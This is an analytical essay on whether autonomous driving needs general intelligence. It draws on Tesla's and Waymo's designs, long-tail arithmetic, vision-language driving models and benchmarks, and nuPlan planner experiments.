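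In his February talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, called self-driving "an AI problem", not a sensor problem, because the system has to understand the world and what other people will do. He showed one car waiting for a flock of chickens to cross, including a straggler, and another backing away from geese standing in the road. To write this behaviour by hand, a programmer would need a "chicken leg detector" and a forecast of each bird's next move, whereas Tesla's network learned it from data. In a June talk, he said Tesla was trying to capture "the essence of driving". On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (Tesla, 2026), Musk described the car, the humanoid robot Optimus and a program that operates a computer screen as the same problem, "photons in, controls out", and Elluswamy rejected the view that safe driving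 needs detailed maps.

### The argument in steps

Put together, what Musk, kraemahz and others have said amounts to this:

1. A car that drives on any public road will meet an unlimited variety of situations.
2. Handling an unfamiliar situation takes an understanding of objects, of physics and of what other people intend.
3. No map, rulebook or collection of examples can hold that understanding in advance, because nobody can write down what nobody has thought of.
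4. So a car that drives on any public road needs general intelligence.

Some of the hazards that kraemahz lists show why understanding matters for driving. One is a road whose edge has eroded, leaving a dangerous drop. The map shows a road there, and from the driver's seat the tarmac may look whole. A person who sees brown water running out from under it slows down, drawing on general knowledge that water carries soil away, that tarmac with nothing beneath it breaks, and that a car is heavier than the cyclist who has just ridden across.

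A police officer directing traffic by hand is a more common case. Engineers could train software to recognise the few standard gestures, but a driver also has to work out that the officer's raised palm is meant for the next lane, that the beckoning hand overrides the red light, and that a second officer by the patrol car is only greeting a colleague. If the officer points at the driver, then at a gap in the barrier, and shrugs, most people would understand, even though no manual explains the gesture.

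Better vision would not help much in spotting kraemahz's fake road workers, because their jackets and cones can be identical to those of real workers and only their purpose differs. A suspicious driver might notice that nobody has dug anything up, or that it is midnight and the men are looking at the cargo.

### How long the tail is

Roads surely vary endlessly, but an endless list of situations can still add up to very little driving time. The total depends heavily on how quickly the situations get rarer, as two invented examples show.

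Suppose the most common kind of odd situation occurs once in 20 hours of driving, the next once in 40, the next once in 80, and so on forever. Because each rate is half the one before, all the kinds after the twentieth together occur about once in ten million hours. A car that could handle only the 20 most common kinds would then meet the ten-million-hour target that Mobileye's customers set, even though there would be infinitely many kinds it couldn't handle.

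Now suppose instead that the $n$th commonest kind turns up once in $10n^2$ hours, which is once in 10 hours, then 40, then 90. The kinds still get rarer without limit, but more slowly. The total rate of everything beyond the first $N$ kinds is

$$\sum_{n>N} \frac{1}{10n^2} \approx \frac{1}{10N},$$

so the same target requires a million kinds. Collecting examples won't get there. Elluswamy puts the output of Tesla's whole fleet at roughly 500 years of driving a day, which is 1.6 billion hours a year. In a year the fleet could expect to see only about the 12,600 commonest kinds. A car that had learned every one of them perfectly would still meet something new every 126,000 hours. That would make the car deadlier than human drivers, with their one fatal accident per million hours, if more than one in eight of these surprises killed someone.

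This slowly thinning tail is the best support for the general-AI view, because it means that a safe car must cope with kinds of situation its makers have never recorded. Nobody knows the tail's shape, but Musk's experience suggests that it thins slowly. In January 2026 he said that the real challenge was the long tail, rather than reaching 99 per cent, and that it takes several years to get from software that "sort of works" to software much safer than a person (Tesla North's *Elon Musk* (2026)). He had promised full autonomy by 2018 and a million robotaxis by 2020, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). The missed dates are evidence that driving is hard, but they don't show that it needs general intelligence.

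The problem is also smaller than the number of situations suggests, because many of them call for the same response. Elluswamy describes the network as taking in about two billion tokens (small units of data) from 30 seconds of video and other inputs, and producing two numbers, for steering and acceleration. Whether the obstacle is a sofa, a fallen tree or a dead deer, the car should slow down and go round if the way is clear. Other cases are harder to group. Elluswamy gives the example of a deep puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. Whether it should do so depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the car can see, and he thinks separate rules about puddles and lanes could never settle it.

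### What an unfamiliar situation demands

The roboticist Missy Cummings made the case based on common-sense reasoning in a paper that Jalopnik recommended to Musk. She distinguished "bottom-up" reasoning, which starts from what the sensors detect, from "top-down" reasoning, in which expectations fill in what the sensors miss. A person can recognize a stop sign half covered by leaves and, in Jalopnik's example, knows not to obey one printed on a billboard. When a system gets such cases wrong, engineers usually add training examples. Cummings doubted that they could keep doing this, since every new sensor and condition needs more data. Jalopnik's writer went further and said that no autonomous system could reason from the top down.

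TechTalks had argued similarly a year earlier. A driver who sees an unattended toddler on the pavement for the first time knows to take extra care, and a driver who meets a stray elephant knows to go another way without needing previous examples. On this account, neural networks only fill in the gaps between the examples they have seen, while people learn rules about causes and apply them to new cases, so more data would never make a network trustworthy.

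Later events count against the strong version of this claim. In 2020 Musk admitted that Tesla's system worked less well in China, because most of the engineering was in the United States. But in June 2026 Elluswamy showed a customer's car on a narrow Chinese mountain road, reversing a long way to let an oncoming car pass, and said that Tesla had trained the first version it released there on no Chinese data. In another clip, a Tesla begins to brake while the car ahead, which is about to spin into a barrier, is still moving away from the Tesla's path. Tesla chose the clips, though, and drivers in China were supervising the system, so the clips do not show how often it fails. Local examples also still help. In Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) for the first quarter, Elluswamy said that the version for the Netherlands used the same design and training procedure but more European data.

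The claim that no system can reason from expectations is also out of date. Elluswamy showed Tesla's model reasoning in text that a road was blocked and that it had to change its route. In January 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo, an open model meant to reason through rare driving situations (NVIDIA, 2026).

The concern that networks may mistake correlations for causes has held up better. A network that takes in two billion tokens and puts out two numbers can find many patterns that fit its training data for the wrong reason. Elluswamy's example is a network that learns to brake when the branches of a tree shake. Such a network could drive well through thousands of clips and then fail on a windless day. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) described researchers as divided over whether engineers must build causal reasoning into networks or whether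 enough well-chosen data will do. Tesla relies on data, but it also trains the network to produce a three-dimensional picture of the scene, and sometimes an explanation in words, along with the driving action, so that engineers can check how the car interpreted the scene as well as what it did. Tesla therefore accepts that handling new situations takes some understanding of the scene, but it disagrees with the sceptics about where that understanding can come from.

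### Why a teenager learns faster

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the same point by comparing learning speeds. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Tesla's fleet drives over 200,000 times as much every day, but the company still had not released unsupervised driving to its customers by October 2026.

The comparison shows that the teenager starts with something a driving network lacks, but not that this is general intelligence. By sixteen, a person has spent around 90,000 waking hours watching things fall, roll and collide, and guessing what other people are about to do. After that, a new driver mostly has to learn the controls, the rules and some judgement of speed. If this explains the teenager's advantage, a system could catch up by training on the world before training on roads, which need not give it every other human ability. Slow learning is also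 weak evidence about how well a system will eventually drive, and software that needs a million times as much practice as a person only has to learn once before it can run in every car.

A commenter under the 2021 TechTalks article made a related argument about the driving age. Drivers have to read the intentions of pedestrians, other drivers and officials, mostly without words, and the commenter thought this is why societies make people wait to drive even though younger people can manage the controls. This is a fair point about what driving involves, but the driving age may also exist to keep reckless people off the road, and some causes of recklessness, such as showing off to friends, don't apply to software.

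Some of the understanding can also stay with the people who train the car. In 2021 Karpathy's team wrote more than 200 triggers, conditions that flagged moments worth checking, such as entering a tunnel or following a car with something on its roof. When someone in the audience asked whether software could write the triggers, Karpathy said they were something "you as a person have to intuit". Step 3, the claim that no collection of examples can hold the understanding a driver needs, is true of a collection made once and left alone, but less clearly true of one that intelligent people keep extending.

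### Decisions that take seconds, and people who attack the car

In the comments on kraemahz's post, ChristianKl replied that a car only makes decisions of the kind people make in a few seconds, so it can do without much of what AGI would do. Tesla's design fits this. The software sends the car a command 36 times a second, and Elluswamy suggests that 30 seconds of history may be enough to drive on. A system limited to such short spans couldn't write a novel or run a company, so it would lack a large part of what AGI means.

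A decision made in half a second can still draw on broad knowledge learned over years, as slowing down for the toddler does. Other driving decisions take minutes. The car on the mountain road had to keep reversing until it found room, and a driver at a closed bridge may need to read a notice, ask a local and plan another way home.

The commenter quanticle doubted that people handle the attacks kraemahz described well, and wanted engineers to design the car around the rules people actually follow instead of the written ones. The doubt matters for Level 5 because its standard is a typically skilled person, who does not outwit robbers.

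A third commenter, Viliam, raised a stronger objection than quanticle had considered. If a group of people blocks a road, a person may realise that it is a robbery and keep driving, while a driverless car will stop. A crime that isn't worth trying against human drivers may therefore be worth trying against driverless cars. Viliam even imagined robbers using dummies or cardboard silhouettes instead of people. The long-tail arithmetic assumed that each kind of situation occurs at a fixed rate, but attackers look for whatever the car handles badly and then make it common. A trick that works on one car will probably work on every car running the same software. The company can also fix the software in every car at once, and, as ChristianKl noted, a car has the advantage of ignoring a gun. So the case against needing general AI doesn't fully account for attacks, though a company that responds quickly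 may solve much of the problem without putting general AI in each car.

Kraemahz closed by asking whether driving better than average in normal traffic makes up for driving worse than people in extreme cases. TechTalks argued in 2020 that even a lower accident rate would not be enough, because a car should also make decisions in a way that resembles the human mind. The first commenter objected that safety compared with human drivers is "THE metric". The commenter seems right as far as passengers and regulators are concerned, because a car that rarely crashes is no less safe if its crashes are strange. But extreme cases still matter to whether a car can drive wherever a person can.

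### What "general" has to mean

Step 4 uses "general" loosely. It could mean able to drive on any road, able to make sense of anything that turns up on a road, or able to do most tasks that a person can. Steps 1 to 3 are about things that happen on roads, so they support only the first two meanings. Concluding that driving requires AGI takes another premise, that nobody can build an understanding good enough for roads without also building the abilities needed for everything else.

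Musk's "a large part of real-world AI" is weaker than AGI because he uses "real-world AI" to mean seeing and acting in the physical world, and a system could do much of that without being able to write a letter. According to Electrek (2026), he claimed in 2023 that Tesla had worked out "some aspects of AGI". He usually uses "AGI" to mean technology smarter than the smartest person, according to Molla's *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, and driving plainly does not need that. When he predicted in March 2026 that Tesla would be among the first to build AGI, he was looking ahead to Optimus. Tesla's taxis were already carrying passengers around Austin with no supervisor on board, so even on his account some driverless cars came before AGI.

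The further premise depends partly on transfer. If a network that learned to drive could then fold laundry with little extra training, road understanding and general understanding would be close to the same thing. Tesla hopes for something like this. Kurek's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* describes the company's wheeled and legged robots as aiming at "general-purpose capability" like that of people and animals. But Tesla trains the underlying network on data from all its robots, so success on a legged robot would not show that the network had learned the skill from driving alone. On the second-quarter call, Musk also said that no humanoid robot could yet do generalized tasks. Cars have got much further than humanoid robots, which suggests that driving is the narrower problem, though hands are also harder to build than wheels.

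### Whether the argument reaches Level 4

The argument is about Level 5, a car that can drive on any public road. A Level 4 operator can partly reject step 1 by leaving the crumbling mountain road out of the car's domain, but it cannot leave out people. Fake road workers can set up their cones on a street that Waymo has surveyed to the centimetre, and a police officer can start directing traffic at any junction in the city. Limiting the domain therefore removes most of the variety in places but much less of the variety in what people do.

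A Level 4 car can stop safely and let someone off-site look at a scene it can't interpret. It therefore needs to detect that it can't interpret the scene, which is easier than working out what is happening. Stopping is a poor response if the car is blocking an ambulance, or if people have put out cones to make it stop. Jalopnik's writer proposed going further and maintaining a network of roads where situations that need top-down reasoning rarely arise. TechTalks suggested fitting roads with sensors and keeping pedestrians off some of them. It reports that some experts call such restrictions "moving the goalposts", which is a fair description if the goal is Level 5.

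Tesla's plans now look more like Level 4 than Musk's 2019 remarks about geofences suggested. In April 2026 Musk said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars gradually, once Tesla felt that "a particular geography is confirmed to be safe", because a city may have unusually complex junctions, bad road markings or difficult weather. He guessed that this would begin in the fourth quarter. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October the company was promising it for the following year. Elluswamy expects the taxi service to move from opening one city at a time to operating in whole states. A state is still a limited domain, but it has far too many roads for anyone to check each one for hazards. A car that drives them all will need nearly as much understanding of unfamiliar situations as a Level 5 car.

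## The case for broad world knowledge without general intelligence

Nobody can list every strange thing that will happen on a state's roads, but people have already written about most kinds. Books, news reports and web pages describe fires, floods, parades and escaped cattle, usually for reasons unrelated to driving. On the middle view, a model trained on a great deal of such text, along with images and driving data, can learn the common sense that maps and traffic rules leave out, without being generally intelligent.

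Waymo now builds its software this way. It uses a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together and can describe a scene and reason about it.

### Waymo's fast and slow parts

Waymo described the design in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. Two networks process sensor data in parallel. The fast one combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It produces a list of objects and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode what the network has detected without naming it. The slow one is the vision-language model, which uses camera data. Waymo trained it using Gemini, a general-purpose model made by its sister company Google, and then trained it further on driving. Waymo started with Gemini because of its "extensive world knowledge", which Waymo expects to help with rare and complicated scenes.

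Both networks feed a third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, proposes paths for the car, and sends signals to the separate layer that checks those paths. It also produces high-definition maps, so Waymo, which argues for detailed maps, now gets maps from the same model that plans the driving.

Waymo's full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce what the teacher does, a process called distillation. Dolgov said in *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024) that this works much better than training a small model directly. Waymo makes two more teachers from the same base, one to simulate traffic and one, the Critic, to find poor driving in recorded trips. Engineers use what the Critic finds to retrain the driving model, then test the new version in simulation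 and deploy it. The improvement Waymo describes comes from repeating this cycle.

### A burning car beside a clear lane

Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead, with room to get past. Everything the car has measured or stored in advance supports driving on. The lidar measures a gap wide enough for the car, the map shows a lane there, and traffic law does not obviously forbid using it. The path checker would probably approve a route through the gap too, since the car wouldn't hit anything.

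A person would hesitate because of what they know about fires. A tyre or fuel tank may burst, smoke may hide somebody, and firefighters will soon need the road. Text and pictures contain plenty of this knowledge, and a model trained on them can signal that the car should avoid the road ahead. The car can then take another route or turn round, using lidar to measure distances and the map to find somewhere to turn.

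The signal can be crude. The advice is the same whether the fire is 60 or 65 metres away, so a poor sense of distance does little harm. There is also time to work out a response, because a car travelling at 30 mph whose cameras pick up the smoke from 200 metres has about 15 seconds before it reaches the fire.

An engineer who thought of burning cars could write a rule for them too. If the vision-language model works as hoped, it would also cover a fallen power line or a wedding party dancing in the street, without a rule for each. In August 2026, Waymo gave a more ordinary example, a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision, and described the slow model's contribution as "hints" to the rest of the system. Neither account gives a figure for how often a hint changes what the car does.

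### What happens when a language model drives alone

Waymo has tried having a vision-language model do all the driving. In an early 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Dolgov said that anyone can train an off-the-shelf model of this kind to produce paths instead of text, and that it will drive "pretty darn well" in normal conditions. He said it was still "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs, though it might be good enough for driver assistance.

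He was talking about a model that Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built in *EMMA* from Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, the smallest Gemini of its generation. It took in camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text, and it output the car's future positions, also as text. It used no lidar, radar or detailed map.

One of their experiments comes close to measuring how much general knowledge helps. The model had to predict a car's next three seconds of driving on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short driving scenes. The error was the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. A version trained from random settings had an error of 0.37 m. Starting from Gemini, with its general training, cut the error by 5 cm to 0.32 m, and also training on Waymo's huge private store of driving data cut it by another 3 cm to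 0.29 m.

That is a weak test of common sense, though. A simple network that relied on the car's own recent movement scored 0.35 m, because in many of these scenes the car just carries on as before, as Hwang and colleagues point out. Some of what Gemini contributed was also linguistic. When the model wrote out the layout of the lanes, putting punctuation between the points improved accuracy by up to 10 per cent, a gain unrelated to knowledge of things like fires. The examples from the road are more relevant. The model slowed for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels, and it followed a traffic controller's signal to proceed. But the researchers picked these examples, so they show what the model can do, not how often it does it.

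The model also learned to give reasons along with its path. It named the objects that mattered, described what they were doing, and chose one of 12 decisions, such as braking and then keeping a low speed. This improved planning by 6.7 per cent on Waymo's own data, though a general description of the weather and the road added nothing. Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the model gave its reasons before or after the path. Reasons given after the path can't have shaped it, so the benefit seems to come from having learned to give reasons.

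NVIDIA put more weight on reasoning in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the research behind its Alpamayo models. It started with a vision-language model trained on 3.7 million questions and answers meant to teach physical common sense. NVIDIA then prepared 700,000 driving clips, each with a decision and its cause, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping out. The model writes a short explanation of this kind, and a second network uses the explanation and the images to produce a path.

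On ordinary scenes, the model that gave reasons had an average error of 0.794 m over six seconds, 4.8 per cent less than the 0.834 m of a model trained on the same clips without reasons. On scenes chosen for difficulty, the improvement was about 12 per cent. In 75 hard simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11 per cent of the time with reasons and 17 per cent without. The rate of close encounters fell from 4 per cent to 3, well within the margin of error, and a score counting only those that were the car's fault barely changed. These results fit the middle view, which predicts modest help in general and more where driving is hard, but 75 scenarios are few. Both models also had the same starting point, so the experiment measures the effect of stated reasons, not of broad knowledge.

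Wayve, a London company, has worked on similar models. LINGO-2 (2024) steered a car on public roads while generating commentary on its driving. Wayve later trained SimLingo in simulation to match its language to its actions.

### Too slow and bad at distances

Waymo says it keeps the vision-language model away from the controls because the model is too slow for real-time control and lacks enough spatial awareness on its own. Timings of research models give an idea of how slow such models are. *FlashDrive* (2026), which presents a method for speeding them up, reports timings for Alpamayo 1, and Hwang and colleagues timed a version of EMMA that they had stripped down for speed, partly by removing the model's stated reasons.

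| Model | Time per decision | Distance travelled at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 in NVIDIA's road tests | 99 ms | 1.3 m |
| Alpamayo 1 before *FlashDrive* | 704 ms | 9.4 m |
| Alpamayo 1 with *FlashDrive* | 155 ms | 2.1 m |
| EMMA, version built for speed | about 330 ms | 4.5 m |

The Alpamayo figures probably differ so much because the hardware and settings did. A nine-metre delay is far too long if a child runs out but hardly matters for a fire 200 metres away, so it makes sense for a slow system to advise a fast one that drives. The delay is also shrinking. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) estimates that even in a data centre, with 2025 hardware, the text-producing step takes about 114 ms, and that this will fall below 100 ms around 2027. According to Dolgov, Waymo does nothing in the cloud that the car needs in real time. If speed were the only problem, Waymo might not need separate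 fast and slow systems for much longer.

Weak spatial sense looks harder to fix. EMMA handled at most four camera frames at a time and could not use lidar, and its advantage over other systems at locating objects shrank with distance. In one failure that Hwang and colleagues published, it missed a distant oncoming vehicle for one frame while planning to move left. In 2024, Dolgov also listed hallucination as a weakness, where a model confidently reports something that isn't there. A hallucinated fire would only cause a detour, but a hallucinated gap in traffic could kill someone, which is a good reason to use such a model for advice and lidar for measuring gaps.

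### Whether the stated reasons steer the car

Several papers from the second half of 2026 tested whether driving models act on the common sense they express. The models that researchers have released mostly did badly.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about real scenes. It sorts what the cameras could see into things affecting the car now, things that soon could, and things that were merely visible. At a junction, these might be a green light, a pedestrian waiting by the crossing and a parked car. Some questions ask what would have happened if the scene had been different. Three general vision-language models averaged about 66 per cent, while ten models specialised for driving averaged 48 per cent. Guessing would get about 46 per cent.

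Alpamayo-1.5 scored 37 per cent, almost 34 points below the general model it was built from. Another driving model scored only two points below its general counterpart. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training rewards. Models lost most when the reward tied their reasoning to recorded paths, and least when it scored their answers separately. Wayve's SimLingo got 34 per cent, though it had learned in a simulator and the test used real photographs. Some scores were well below chance, which suggests that some models also had trouble with the format, since the software marked unreadable answers wrong. Even so, a company can start with a model that has common sense and train some of it away while teaching it to drive.

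A model may retain world knowledge without using it to steer. Across the 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between answering well and predicting the path well. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the link directly by rewriting a model's explanation and measuring how its path changed. They compared edits that changed the meaning, such as turning a reason for moving left into a reason for moving right, with edits that kept it. They also measured the effect of blanking out the cameras. The largest effect of changing the meaning, in Alpamayo-1.5, was about 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras.

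The researchers also checked whether the models' unedited explanations matched their paths. When Alpamayo-1.5 gave a reason for going left or right, its path ended up on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Another model, AutoVLA, matched in 187 of 202. But AutoVLA reacted more to having its explanation deleted than to most changes in the explanation's meaning, so the match does not show that the explanation caused the path. When the researchers edited a truck or other key object out of the images, the models' new explanations stopped mentioning it, so the explanations did at least depend on the scene.

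NVIDIA had seen a version of this problem earlier. When it rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for good explanations, the explanations improved, but the driving got slightly worse and matched the explanations less often. Adding a reward for agreement between them raised the consistency score, on NVIDIA's own measure, from 0.53 to 0.85 and also reduced the path error. Manalu and colleagues' result for the later Alpamayo-1.5 suggests that the problem remained. Training on what-if questions has not obviously helped either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that it mostly changed which actions a model tended to choose, without tying the choices more closely to what was in the picture.

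Waymo's design may avoid some of this, because its slow model passes signals to a decoder and the path need not depend on a written sentence. The same kind of experiment would still be worth running on it: engineers could delete the fire signal, or replace it with a false one, and measure how far the planned path moves.

### Expert intelligence instead of general intelligence

Shashua of Mobileye has a different reason for thinking that AI can do without generality. In *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024) argue that generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, since humanity's great achievements often come from people with deep expertise in one field. They propose artificial expert intelligence instead, but don't discuss driving. Shashua co-founded a start-up, AAI, to develop expert intelligence for science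 and engineering problems, according to CTech's *Amnon Shashua's new AI venture aims to push the limits of machine learning*.

Its central worry is that errors pile up in long chains of reasoning. If each step goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, a chain of $k$ steps is right throughout with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^k \approx e^{-k\epsilon}.$$

If a system makes one error per hundred steps, it gets a five-step chain right 95 per cent of the time, but a hundred-step chain only 37 per cent of the time. The proposed remedy is to test each step while solving the problem. The system generates several candidates for the next step, tries each on random examples using a checker that can distinguish right results from wrong ones, and keeps the candidates that never fail.

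A candidate with an error rate above $\epsilon$ passes $m$ such tests with probability below $e^{-\epsilon m}$. With 100 candidates and about 9,200 tests, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that any candidate with an error rate above one in a thousand passes every test. This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). If no candidate passes, the system outputs "don't know".

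The method doesn't suit decisions at the wheel, because a car approaching a fire can't run 9,200 trials or check immediately whether a step in its reasoning was right. It does suit a vision-language model used as an adviser. Reasoning from smoke to fire to danger to a detour takes only a few steps, and 95 per cent accuracy would be useful for a hint, though far too low for control. A Level 4 car can also do the equivalent of answering "I don't know" by stopping and asking a person.

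The paper opens with a question from the Talmud, whether to prefer a scholar with broad knowledge of many subjects or one with exceptional sharpness in a single subject. AGI would have both qualities. Shashua's expert is mainly the sharp scholar, while Waymo's slow model is closer to the broad one, since it has some knowledge of almost everything and doesn't need to excel in any one subject. Both proposals give up generality, but each keeps a different one of the two qualities, and evidence for one proposal isn't evidence for the other.

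### Does borrowing Gemini concede the argument?

Someone who thinks driving needs general AI can reply that Waymo has conceded the point, because Gemini comes out of Google's effort to build general AI. I think this reply has some merit.

The model learned about fires and roads by training on a broad range of human writing, which also taught it much else, including how to write letters and computer code.

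The bundle still fell far short of AGI. The Gemini model inside EMMA was small enough to run on a phone, and it could not do most of what a person can. The smaller student models also don't have to keep the parts of the bundle that a car doesn't need, such as the ability to write letters. If a distilled model in a car understands roads well enough, that understanding can exist without general intelligence, however the teacher model got its knowledge.

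A stronger version of the reply is that, if the long tail of rare situations thins out slowly, a car meant to go anywhere may keep needing better teachers until the teacher is effectively a general intelligence. Dolgov reports that larger teachers keep producing better students. Distillation could also leave gaps, because a student learns from the teacher's answers to particular training scenes and may not learn what the teacher would do in a scene unlike any of them. These points matter little for a taxi service in a limited domain, which can stop improving its teacher once the service is safe enough, but they remain open questions for Level 5.

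### Does it help in ordinary traffic?

Critics on the other side say a language model adds little to everyday driving, and the results mostly support them. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) tested this directly by taking a finished planner, which proposes and scores many possible paths, and using facts from a vision-language model to remove or shorten the paths that conflicted with them. Limiting paths by the free distance ahead helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing, and it made the planner worse in scenes where it was doing well.

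A slow model's false alarms are likely to outnumber its real ones. Suppose the model checks the road once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a million, or about once every 278 hours. If a scene that needs the model's input occurs once in a thousand hours, false alarms will outnumber real ones by more than three to one. A system that always acted on the model's alarms would mostly be responding to false ones, so the decoder has to weigh each alarm against its other inputs.

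World knowledge that helps only rarely can still matter a lot for safety. If a car met a scene it couldn't understand once in a thousand hours, and one such scene in a thousand ended in a death, those scenes alone would match the human rate of one fatal accident per million hours. Understanding them would barely change the car's average error on ordinary roads.

General knowledge also does not replace practice. Dolgov said that connecting Waymo's software to vision-language models had produced strong results in situations where it had few or no training examples. But he would not move the San Francisco system directly to London or Tokyo, where Waymo still had to collect local data and check the system. He said winter driving requires heated sensors and a good deal of work on controlling a car on slippery surfaces, which a vision-language model does not provide.

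### Telling a knowledgeable model from an intelligent one

Handling a burning car well doesn't show whether a self-driving car has general intelligence or only broad knowledge, because the right response is in its training text. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues adopt a definition from the AI researcher François Chollet that distinguishes the two. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. They add that the learning has to happen while the system is in use. By that standard, if a car improves only when its maker releases a new version, the company has the intelligence and the car has only knowledge.

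A test would therefore need something the car could not have learned from text. On a closed track, the organisers could invent a local custom, such as that a driver with a blue cone on the roof gives way to everyone. The car would watch a few vehicles follow the custom, with no retraining allowed, and then meet a vehicle with a blue cone at a junction. The organisers would count how many examples the car needed before it changed its path correctly. Including green cones that meant nothing would show whether the car had learned the custom or had only become more cautious around cones. The organisers should score the car's path and ignore its explanation, because the two are only loosely connected in the models that Manalu and colleagues examined.

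The what-if questions in *CausalDriveBench* don't test whether a model can learn something new, because anyone who knows about traffic lights can work out whether the car would have gone if the light had been red. A person would probably learn what the blue cone means after two or three examples. A model with only broad knowledge might handle the burning car at first sight but never learn the cone. If cars driven by such models drive whole cities more safely than people do, driving there doesn't need intelligence in Chollet's sense. If their worst failures come where a driver has to learn a new custom on the spot, the case that driving needs general AI will be much stronger.

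## What experiments show about driving with and without a map

Engineers can test the need for a map more directly than the need for general intelligence, because they can remove the map, rerun the same software and compare the results. Few published studies do exactly that. In the best-known experiment, every competitor had a perfect map, so it only shows how well a car can drive with one.

### Following the middle of a mapped lane

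In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners, the software that chooses a car's path, in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds. In closed-loop tests the planner controls the car, so its mistakes affect what happens next. In open-loop tests it only predicts where the human driver went, and the recording continues regardless. Closed-loop scores run from 0 to 100 and reward progress, comfort and safe distances. A crash usually reduces the score for that test to zero.

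The planner PDM-Closed has no trained parts. It searches the map for a chain of lanes along the route and uses their centreline as a reference. It generates 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds with three positions (on the centreline, or a metre to its left or right). It assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction, simulates each plan for four seconds, scores it with a formula much like nuPlan's, and follows the best one. If the best plan would still lead to a crash within two seconds, it brakes hard.

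The speed in each proposal comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers published in 2000:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (g_0/g)^2\,\bigr]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $a$ its acceleration limit, $g$ the gap to the car in front and $g_0$ the gap it wants to keep. The exponent $\delta$ sets how late the car eases off as it nears its target speed. On an empty road the last term disappears and the car speeds up until $v = v_0$. When the gap shrinks to $g_0$, the last term cancels the 1 and the car can no longer gain speed. The formula contains nothing about the road, and the map supplies the lane, its centre position and the speed limit.

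Dauner and colleagues ran the planners through 1,118 scenarios twice, once with the other cars repeating their recorded movements and once with the other cars reacting.

| Planner | Others repeat the recording | Others react |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model alone (rules) | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN (the best learned planner) | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 53 | 50 |
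| The human driver's recorded path | 94 | 80 |

The learned planners also had the map, so this result compares rules with learning. It shows that a few rules are enough for most ordinary driving when the planner has a perfect map and knows exactly where everyone is.

In a smaller experiment, Dauner and colleagues trained a simple network without a map, giving it only the car's own motion, and it scored 69 in open-loop tests. Adding the mapped centreline raised this to 85, higher than any of the planners that took in the whole scene. In closed-loop tests, the same addition raised the score only from 51 to 54, since small errors can build up until the car drifts off the road. The errors in metres that Hwang and colleagues reported for EMMA on nuScenes are also open-loop results, so they may not show how well EMMA would drive in closed-loop tests.

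### How much the simulator helped

The reacting cars in nuPlan also follow the Intelligent Driver Model along the mapped lane centres. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced them with cars controlled by a network trained on real traffic, which nudge, yield and cut in. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while the score of a learned planner, Diffusion Planner, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell only from 91.6 to 90.6 and stayed above Diffusion Planner's 88.5. Predictable traffic therefore explains much of PDM-Closed's lead in hard scenarios and little of it in randomly chosen ones. Its effect in the hard scenarios may be smaller than these scores suggest. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that some of nuPlan's scoring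 rules in effect measure closeness to the human's recorded path, which penalises a planner that drives well but differently, and that this partly explains such shifts.

The choice of scenarios mattered more. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the 51 ordinary scenarios in which PDM-Closed had scored below 60. They traced 28 of the low scores to problems with the simulator, such as a test that began with the car off the road or a simulated driver who ran a red light. The ordinary test therefore had little room left to show improvement. They then built a harder test, interPlan, by adding roadworks, crashed cars, jaywalkers and compulsory lane changes to 80 recorded scenes. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42. It scored 18 at roadworks, 9 when it had to overtake through the oncoming lane, and 0 at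 accident sites, where crashed cars blocked its lane and it could not change to another.

The best of the eight existing planners that Hallgarten and colleagues tested scored 42, and the learned ones scored between 4 and 25. The team did better by having a large language model choose the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carry it out. This result gives some support to the middle view that broad knowledge helps most in unusual scenes.

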